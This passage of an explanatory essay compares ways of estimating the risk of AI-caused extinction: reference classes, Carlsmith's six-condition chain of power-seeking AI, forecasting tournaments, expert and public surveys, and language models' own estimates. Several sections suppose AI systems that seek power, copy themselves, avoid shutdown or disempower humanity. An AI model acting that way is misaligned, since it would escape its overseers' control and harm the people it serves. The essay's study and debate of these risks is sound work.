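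Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". He had heard people apply it to extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias, and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The research on students and forecasters supports a much narrower practice, and he worried that people were using it to justify the other methods too. He still valued reference classes and wanted people to say which one they were using.

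Freitas-Groff accepted that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large", but did not think this made comparing classes pointless. Some classes are more plausible than others, and listing them shows what a person must believe to reach a given probability of extinction. In his collection, only the effect of humans on megafauna gives a probability near 50% or higher. Anyone who starts that high should be able to explain why AGI is more like humans arriving in Australia than like the many inventions that people once feared.

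### Whether AI extinction has a reference class

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject using base rates to estimate the risk of AI extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that AI extinction has no reference class because it is "an event like no other". They dismiss animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths because, in their view, none of these is evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

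This criticism is fair if the species class is used to estimate the whole risk. Mammoths never controlled humans, so their fate is not evidence of how likely we are to lose control of AI. It might still be some evidence of what happens to a less capable species once control is lost. Davidson's reference classes for AGI address whether people will build it, but not what it will do.

One reply is that every event is unique in some respects, so nothing has a perfect reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this and say that the difference is "a matter of degree, not kind". They place events on a spectrum by how closely the process behind them resembles the process behind past cases. Coin tosses are at one end, followed by car accidents, where an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past data it uses. Further along are political events such as Greece leaving the eurozone,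 which one could class with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor place human extinction from AI well beyond these political events.

Freitas-Groff's estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of about 1,700, while the insurer's estimates differ by a fifth. A range this wide does little to settle a disagreement about AI, although it does count against a starting probability of one in a billion.

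A good theory could replace past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids without having seen a catastrophic impact, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size and roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a catastrophe. They see no comparable theory for AI. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) reach a similar view in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They list what a formal model would need to test one common argument for extinction, such as an AI that can alter almost anything in its environment, including the restraints on it. They conclude that a model with all the necessary features might be too complex to analyze, whether or not the danger is real.

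Narayanan and Kapoor direct their objection mainly at people who use high estimates to justify restrictions on AI, but it applies equally to low estimates. Thorstad's point that species are hard to kill and the argument from the fate of the mammoths both use mammals as a reference class. Anyone who rejects one of these arguments because AI is unlike anything before it must also reject the other.

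## Risk estimates built from a chain of conditions

Someone who distrusts reference classes can instead list the conditions that must hold for AI to cause a catastrophe, judge how likely each is, and multiply. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant to give them. Carlsmith, who like Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, set the deadline at 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

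### Carlsmith's six conditions

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. The table gives his probability for each condition, assuming all the earlier ones hold.

| Step | Condition, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
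|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Damage | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
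| Disempowerment | Nearly all humans permanently lose power as a result | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. He gave the alignment step only 40% because he was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually encounters. He gave disempowerment 40% partly because people might still regain control after $1 trillion in damage, which is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas.

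These figures are personal judgments, and he said that his total moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which arguments he had in mind. Low values for every step gave him about 1%, and high values gave about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He does not appear to have published new figures for the steps, but raising disempowerment from 40% to 78% would by itself put the total above 10%. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) still puts the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits.

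### The same chain in other hands

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The table shows those of five reviewers: Thorstad, Kokotajlo, the researcher Ben Garfinkel, the philosopher Christian Tarsney and the forecaster Eli Lifland.

| Reviewer | Arrival | Incentives | Alignment | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
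| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad's total is about 1 in 5 million, roughly 8,000 times lower than the 1 in 600 that Pierson and Gibert presented to him, though it covers only one kind of catastrophe, and only until 2070. Most of the difference comes from two steps, the 0.1% for alignment and the 0.5% for disempowerment. The second figure should be the probability of disempowerment given that the first condition has come true. Someone who had seen an event happen after giving it a 1 in 1,000 chance would have good reason to doubt their other views about AI too, so 0.5% seems very low.

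Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because he thought long chains make a risk look smaller than it is.

### Ignorance and the number of steps

Suppose someone knows nothing about any of the conditions and gives each a probability of 50%. The six-condition chain then implies a 1.6% risk of catastrophe, and the three-condition version in Carlsmith's appendix implies 12.5%. If they apply the principle of indifference directly to the catastrophe, they get 50%. Their estimate therefore depends on how they divide up the problem. To reach 12.5% with six conditions, they would have to give each one 71%, and to reach 50% they would have to give each one 89%.

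Carlsmith's own answer hardly changed. His three probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to 4.6%. But this was not an independent check, because he had grown used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep his figures consistent.

The AI researcher Nate Soares was unconvinced by the 5% estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he pointed out that it lies between 1.6% and 12.5%, roughly the range someone would reach by trying to look reasonably uncertain about every step. His own quick estimates were 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

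Whether the conditions are required for survival or for catastrophe matters even more than how many there are. Soares sketched an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. Someone who gives each condition 50% gets a 12.5% chance of survival and an 87.5% chance of catastrophe. If the argument instead listed three conditions required for catastrophe, giving each 50% would produce a 12.5% chance of catastrophe.

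Carlsmith replied that the survival argument depends on whether humanity needs all three conditions. For example, researchers might solve an easy problem without being very competent. This objection is fair, and the same question applies to his own six conditions.

### When multiplying understates the risk

*Multiple stage fallacy*, an online reference entry, illustrates the danger with a forecast by Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Silver may have been right to start low, but a candidate who had already passed four stages probably had better than even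 odds at the next.

According to *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky thought the most important mistake in forecasts built from a chain of conditions is that people often estimate each step using the probabilities they hold today, rather than as if they had already seen the earlier steps happen. He also thought that people avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding steps. He advised against forecasting this way at all.

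A simple example shows how large the error can be. Suppose society is equally likely to be good or bad at handling AI. If it is good, each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 20% chance, and if it is bad, each has an 80% chance. Any one step, considered alone, then has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But the true risk is

(0.2⁶ + 0.8⁶)/2 = 13.1%

A chain can give the right answer here if the forecaster raises the probabilities along the way, because each step that happens is further evidence that society is bad at handling AI. The probabilities for the six steps are then 50%, 68%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%.

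Multiplication is therefore valid, but it needs inputs that people find hard to supply. Carlsmith warned about this in his report, and also that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. In his replies to Soares, he gave the example of a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Stating this as a single claim does not make it likely. But he agreed that shared causes, such as very fast AI progress or incompetent institutions, could link his steps. He was considering a higher figure for disempowerment because a world with $1 trillion of damage from power-seeking AI might already be close to losing control.

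The problem seems to affect skilled forecasters too. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the six conditions to superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Their median probabilities for the steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median for all six conditions together was 1%. Part of this gap may be a statistical artifact, since the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products.

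### Routes the chain leaves out

Power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without meeting all six conditions, so Carlsmith described his 5% as a lower bound. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. His estimate excludes catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as those caused by people misusing AI.

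These other catastrophes could matter as much as the ones he counted. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates that, if AGI arrives by 2070, there is a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it and a 12% chance of one from any cause related to AGI. Lifland raised his 30% to between 35% and 40% when he included every existential catastrophe AI might cause.

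In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026, a revision of a March 2025 paper), the economists Growiec and Prettner describe another way humans could lose control. They expect AI to take over most important decisions once it can do all economically valuable work better than humans, partly because firms that keep slow human managers in charge will lose business to firms that don't. People could therefore give up control voluntarily, step by step, without AI first causing the $1 trillion of damage that Carlsmith's chain requires. The chain would miss a catastrophe that began this way.

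But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that listing more routes can also inflate an estimate. If someone lists six independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 47%. If the correct figure for each is 5%, that chance is only 26%. A person who is reluctant to give any route less than 10% can reach a high total just by thinking of more routes.

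### Which step moves the result most

The table changes one step at a time and keeps the others at Carlsmith's values. The ranges come from the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who gave a figure for every step.

| Step | Range among reviewers | Resulting risk | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 25% to 90% | 2.0% to 7.1% | 3.6 |
| Incentives | 50% to 90% | 3.2% to 5.8% | 1.8 |
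| Alignment | 15% to 80% | 1.9% to 10.3% | 5.3 |
| Damage | 10% to 90% | 0.8% to 7.1% | 9.0 |
| Disempowerment | 20% to 95% | 2.6% to 12.2% | 4.8 |
| Catastrophe | 50% to 98% | 2.7% to 5.3% | 2.0 |

Damage has the largest ratio, but only because one reviewer gave it 10%. Without that estimate, the lowest figure would be 40%, the ratio would fall to 2.3, and alignment would have the largest ratio. Disempowerment has the widest range in percentage points. People who want to settle their disagreement about the total would therefore probably make much more progress by starting with how hard alignment is and whether humans could recover from a serious failure than by arguing about incentives.

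Changing a single step can raise the total to at most 12.8%, by setting either alignment or disempowerment to 100%, but it can lower the total to almost zero. Using Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment and Carlsmith's values for everything else lowers it to about 1 in 7,800. A single confident sceptic can therefore change the result by a far larger factor than a single confident pessimist.

Someone who is now sure that these systems will arrive by 2070 can set that step to 100%, which raises the overall risk estimate to 7.9%. They should probably raise the probabilities of other steps too, because an early arrival leaves less time to solve alignment. Soares told Carlsmith that he would be much more hopeful if AGI came after 2070. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns the chain into an interactive model in which readers can try their own assumptions.

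### Replacing single numbers with distributions

Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, argued in 2022 that using a single number for each step hides the chance that the risk is low. He wrote this for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

Bates surveyed 42 members of online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumed AGI would arrive and left out deliberate misuse. His program picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers to get a simulated risk. It repeated this process 5,000 times. He borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord, who had used it to study why we see no alien civilizations.

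| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Survey estimate before the simulation | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean of the simulated risks | Roughly 15% |
| Median | About 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Share of simulations with a risk below 3% | About 51% |
| Share with a risk of 50% or more | About 5% |

Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. He used 1.6% as his headline figure, though he cared more about the whole distribution than about any average.

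A chain with two steps shows why the results bunch near zero. Suppose each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10% because one low step is enough to make the product low. The median is 9% and the geometric mean of odds gives 12.5%, but the arithmetic mean is 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%.

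When a program draws each step's probability independently, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the steps' means, so adding uncertainty in this way cannot lower the expected risk. Bates's headline figure is low because he used a different average.

His method also mixes answers from people who disagree about AI in general. Nine reviewers, including Thorstad, gave Carlsmith a figure for every step. If we multiply each reviewer's own figures and average the nine results, we get 11.2%. If we instead draw each step's figure from a random reviewer, as Bates did with his respondents, the average falls to 5.6%. Reviewers who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others, and mixing their answers removes this pattern. Bates acknowledged that his method breaks down when the steps are correlated.

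He found that merging some of the steps made extremely low risks rarer but barely changed the geometric mean. This is some evidence that his result did not depend on the exact number of steps, but it does not solve the problem of correlation.

### Which average to bet on

Suppose we are equally likely to be in either of two worlds. An event has a 0.1% chance of happening in one and a 30% chance in the other. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities is 15.05%. The corresponding odds are 1 to 999 and 3 to 7, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 48, or a probability of 2.0%.

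Suppose someone offers us a ticket for $5 that pays $100 if the event happens. A person who trusts the geometric mean values the ticket at $2 and refuses it. But it is worth 10 cents in one world and $30 in the other, an average of $15.05. Someone who buys 1,000 such tickets on separate events pays $5,000 and can expect to collect about $15,000.

The same reasoning applies to paying $5 for a precaution that would prevent a $100 loss. We have to decide before we know which world we are in, so we should use the arithmetic mean. Finding out which world we are in would also be worth some money, and Bates recommended that funders do more research of this kind.

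The geometric mean is easier to justify when the two numbers are different forecasters' opinions about one event, rather than competing hypotheses like Freitas-Groff's reference classes. One advantage is that it gives the same result whether the forecasters pool their estimates before or after updating. Suppose both see new evidence with a Bayes factor of 20. Their probabilities rise to 2.0% and 90%, and the geometric mean is 29% either way. A simple arithmetic mean gives 78% if they pool first and 46% if they update first.

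A defender of the arithmetic mean can answer that the weights need updating too. In the two-world example, the new evidence is about 6.6 times as likely in the high-risk world, so the weight on that world should rise from 50% to 87%. The average is then 78% whether the averaging comes before or after the update.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to a single extreme sceptic. Leaving out Thorstad raises the geometric mean of the nine reviewers' own products from 1.3% to 5.2%, but raises the arithmetic mean only from 11.2% to 12.6%.

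Bates's two main claims therefore need different interpretations of his survey. If the simulated risks describe worlds we might live in, he can say that we probably live in a low-risk one, but the figure to act on is the arithmetic mean, roughly 15%. If they only describe a range of opinions, 1.6% might be a reasonable summary of them, but then we can't infer from the number of simulations below 3% how likely the real risk is to be low.

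The choice between 1.6% and 15% may not matter much for some decisions. Growiec and Prettner calculated how much a planner acting for all of humanity should pay to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and found that even a low probability justifies large investments in safety. A planner who could not eliminate the risk might prefer not to build such AI. That preference reverses only if economic growth can keep raising people's well-being without limit, so that the possible gains outweigh the chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a great deal to make AI safer.

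## Risk estimates from surveys and forecasting tournaments

The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's six conditions put the chance of all six at 1%, a fifth of his estimate. Gaps are at least as large in surveys and tournaments where people estimate the overall risk directly. Different priors may explain part of these gaps, but the results also depend on what evidence participants have seen, who agreed to take part, and how the organizers worded the question.

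### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and experts worked through four stages. Because nobody could check the answers until 2100, the organizers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast.

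| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, despite the payments. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This suggests that some of the disagreement about AI comes from differing views of how fragile humanity is in general.

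People can exchange arguments, agree on the strength of each one, and still disagree about the risk because they started from different priors. But a Bayesian who thinks the other side is well informed should also treat its forecasts as evidence. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked soon enough to embarrass them. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years.

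The superforecasters' figure is low partly because of when they expect AGI to arrive. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction risk when they assumed that AGI, or AI with a similarly large effect on the world, would arrive by 2070. Anyone whose estimate rises this much must give such an arrival less than a 25% chance, because otherwise the risk from early arrival alone would exceed their total estimate. Someone who shared the superforecasters' views but became sure of AGI by 2070 would raise their estimate from 0.38% to over 1.5%, about half the experts' figure.

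The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

### Accuracy about AI progress

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table uses figures from its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probabilities each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

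| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four outcomes aren't independent, because faster progress in general would raise all four. Counting them as a single outcome gives a Bayes factor of about 3 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. Treating them as independent and multiplying the ratios between the columns would give 65.

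Suppose someone initially gives equal weight to the two groups' extinction estimates, for an average of 1.7%. If they treat accuracy about progress as a guide to accuracy about extinction, a factor of 3 in the experts' favor raises their estimate to 2.3%, and a factor of 65 raises it to 3.0%. Even the larger shift is small because the experts' estimate is only 3%.

The tournament gives little reason to make that assumption. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about clean hydrogen. They expected it to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50,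 and it actually cost $7.50. Perhaps the experts expected faster change in technology generally, and that expectation happened to be right for AI.

### Pairing sceptics with concerned experts

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried a smaller and more intensive debate. They brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

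Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than most writers do, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live on but hold no power would not count.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. In terms of odds, the concerned group's median was 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. Debate may not have caused even this much convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the growing attention to AI risk among governments and the public after the release of GPT-4, and another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose.

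Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's best arguments much as the other group would have.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. The table shows median answers to some of these questions.

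| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk estimate now | Risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | Sceptics | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | Sceptics | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
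| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | Concerned | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | Concerned | 5% | 25% | 2% |

The question about METR was one of the best at bringing the groups together, but a typical pair expected the answer to narrow their disagreement only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5%. This is partly because a person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so a sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to their estimate ever reaching 1%. If METR did report such a finding, the median sceptic would treat it as a Bayes factor of about 10. Moving from 0.1% to the concerned group's original 25% would take a factor of 333, or two to three independent findings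 of that strength.

The groups also found different evidence relevant. A theoretical solution to alignment would reduce the median concerned participant's risk estimate almost to zero but would not change the median sceptic's. For each group, the most informative question resolving before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

Some participants disagreed about which direction the evidence pointed. When asked to suppose that the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten raised their risk estimates, eight lowered them and four kept them the same. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of more dangerous AI to come. These participants disagree about Bayes factors, and would still do so if they started from the same prior.

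Concerned participants' answers could also be unstable. When they spent about ten minutes on the question about AI killing people in two events, such events were among those that would raise their risk estimates most. When they spent about an hour on it, the median participant said such events would lower the risk to 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%.

### How much of the gap comes from starting assumptions

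Rosenberg and colleagues did not calculate what share of the disagreement comes from priors, and the 95% that would remain after the METR question is resolved is not an estimate of that share. Participants considered one event at a time, so several events together might close more of the gap. Many of the developments they disagreed about would also come after 2030.

Much of the disagreement was about speed. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. The ratio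 between their odds was only 1.6, although this question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period.

The groups started from different base rates. Sceptics emphasized that the world usually changes slowly and that fears about new technology, such as the Y2K computer bug, had often not come true. Concerned participants pointed to the large mammals that died out when humans arrived, the same record Freitas-Groff used for his highest extinction estimates. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would end humanity's long survival, or that humans would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

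The two groups also set up the problem in opposite ways, much as Soares and Carlsmith had. Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go wrong, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go right.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar pattern in public debate. The study used language models to compare 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Opponents mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. This suggests that better information about today's AI systems would not settle much. However, the interviews don't show whether the forecasts came from priors or from evidence.

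### Asking for odds instead of percentages

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed the public and found that changing how it asked the question affected the answers far more than months of debate did. It first asked 912 college graduates for probabilities as percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning during their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, about 600,000 times lower than the 2% in the first survey.

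This looks like anchoring, in which people's answers move toward numbers they have just seen. Percentages may similarly raise answers, because people mostly use them for chances between 1% and 99%. But the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which had more effect. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by showing some people rare events as percentages and others more common events as odds.

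The experiment shows that most of these people had no settled probability for the survey to measure. It doesn't show that 1 in 30 million is closer to the truth than 2%. Neither number is much use as a public prior, since the same people would probably give a third number if the institute asked the question another way.

An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to anchoring, because many experts already had views on AI risk and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter, who had first suggested anchoring as a possibility, replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new format lowered superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI a thousandfold, to about 1 in 263,000, and experts' estimates ten-thousandfold, to about 1 in 333,000, the experts would be slightly less worried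 than the superforecasters.

The later study gives some reason to doubt that percentages had such a strong effect on superforecasters. One sceptic's initial estimate was 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, so the format did not stop that person from giving a tiny number, though it may still have influenced others.

### Researchers, a Harvard audience and language models

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Three groups have answered this question or a nearly identical one.

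| Group | Date | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Harvard audience before a talk | March 2026 | 89 | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| The same audience afterwards | March 2026 | 89 | 60–80% | 56.9% |
| Language models | November 2026 | 241 | 10% | 10.2% |

The researchers' mean estimate is more than three times their median because a minority gave very high answers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so neither the mean nor the median reflects a consensus in the field.

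*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares speak about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the talk. People who attend such a talk are probably more worried about AI than most, which may explain much of the difference between their answers and the researchers'.

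The wording also differed. Kestin and Soares told their respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who thinks there is an even chance that governments will intervene and remove the danger could answer 50% to this version and 25% to the original. Their respondents also chose from seven ranges, only one below 5%, whereas the researchers could enter any number. AI had also advanced a great deal since 2023, which could have changed the researchers' answers.

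The event itself had a much smaller effect, raising the average estimate by about six percentage points, equivalent to a Bayes factor of 1.3. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This fits the idea that people are persuaded mainly by arguments they haven't heard before, though some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

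Knowledge of the arguments might explain some disagreement among researchers too. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that those least worried about catastrophe were also least familiar with ideas from AI safety. For example, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same things, such as resources. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, so the correlation doesn't show that reading about it causes worry. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship program. In the Harvard audience, familiarity with the arguments did not correlate significantly with people's estimates before the talk.

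### What the language models' agreement shows

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the researchers' question, five times at each available reasoning setting. The middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times as large as that of the models' estimates.

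Agreement among these models is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts would be, because the models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, forecasters, researchers or similar authorities. Developers also train models in how to answer sensitive questions, possibly in similar ways.

A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n models is only as reliable as the average of

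n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models count as two. With a correlation of 0.1, they count as fewer than ten. Nobody knows the actual correlation, because nobody knows the true risk against which to measure the errors.

Kauk's results are good evidence of what people will probably hear if they ask a current model about AI risk, but weak evidence about the risk itself. Anyone who has already taken the expert surveys into account would count much of the same evidence twice by adding these results. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to capability, so the estimates might be higher because more capable models assess the danger better, or only because they have absorbed more of what people have written about it. Kauk suggests testing whether the models' estimates stay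 the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

### Separating priors from everything else

Converting these comparisons to odds puts them on one scale.

| Comparison | What differed | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Public's AI extinction estimate, as a percentage or as "1 in X" | Format and examples | About 600,000 |
| Concerned participants and sceptics, before debate | People chosen because they disagreed | 333 |
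| The same people, after debate | As above, plus eight weeks of argument and news | 208 |
| Harvard audience before the talk and AI researchers, by median | People, wording and date | 19 |
| Tournament experts and superforecasters, on AI extinction | People | 8 |
| Harvard audience after and before the talk, by mean | About an hour of talk and discussion | 1.3 |

Changing the wording of the question produced the largest ratio between estimates, but the people asked had probably thought little about the question, and the ratio may be much smaller for experts. The ratio of 333 is large partly because Rosenberg and colleagues selected people with very different estimates, so it doesn't measure how common such disagreements are. The arguments in the debate and at the talk changed people's estimates by small factors, but most participants in both had already encountered many of those arguments.

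Everyone who answered these surveys already knew something about AI, so their estimates were posteriors rather than priors. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe could have started at 0.1% and seen evidence with a Bayes factor of 111 in favor, or started at 50% and seen evidence with a factor of 9 against. To tell these two people apart, a survey would also have to ask how strong they think each piece of evidence is. Rosenberg and colleagues came closest by asking how future events would change people's estimates, but they did not ask the same about the evidence people already had.

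## The same questions answered with each prior

Survey answers about AI risk already combine a prior with years of evidence. Priors are easier to compare if we fix the question and a bare record, and change only the rule that turns the record into an answer. The first question is whether humans will go extinct within 100 years. The second is whether people will succeed within ten years at something they have been trying to do since 1956. The tables contain original calculations from published formulas and records, and the cited authors may not endorse the results.

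### Human extinction within 100 years

| Method | Record | Calculation | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class of mass extinctions | One every 30 million years | 100/30,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| Jeffreys prior, by centuries | 2,000 centuries | 1/4,002 | 0.025% |
| Laplace's rule, by centuries | 2,000 centuries | 1/2,002 | 0.05% |
| Lindy's law, by years | 200,000 years | 100/200,100 | 0.05% |
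| Lindy's law, by births | 100 billion births, with 14 billion more in the next century | 14/114 | 12% |
| Lindy's law, since 1945 | 81 years | 100/181 | 55% |
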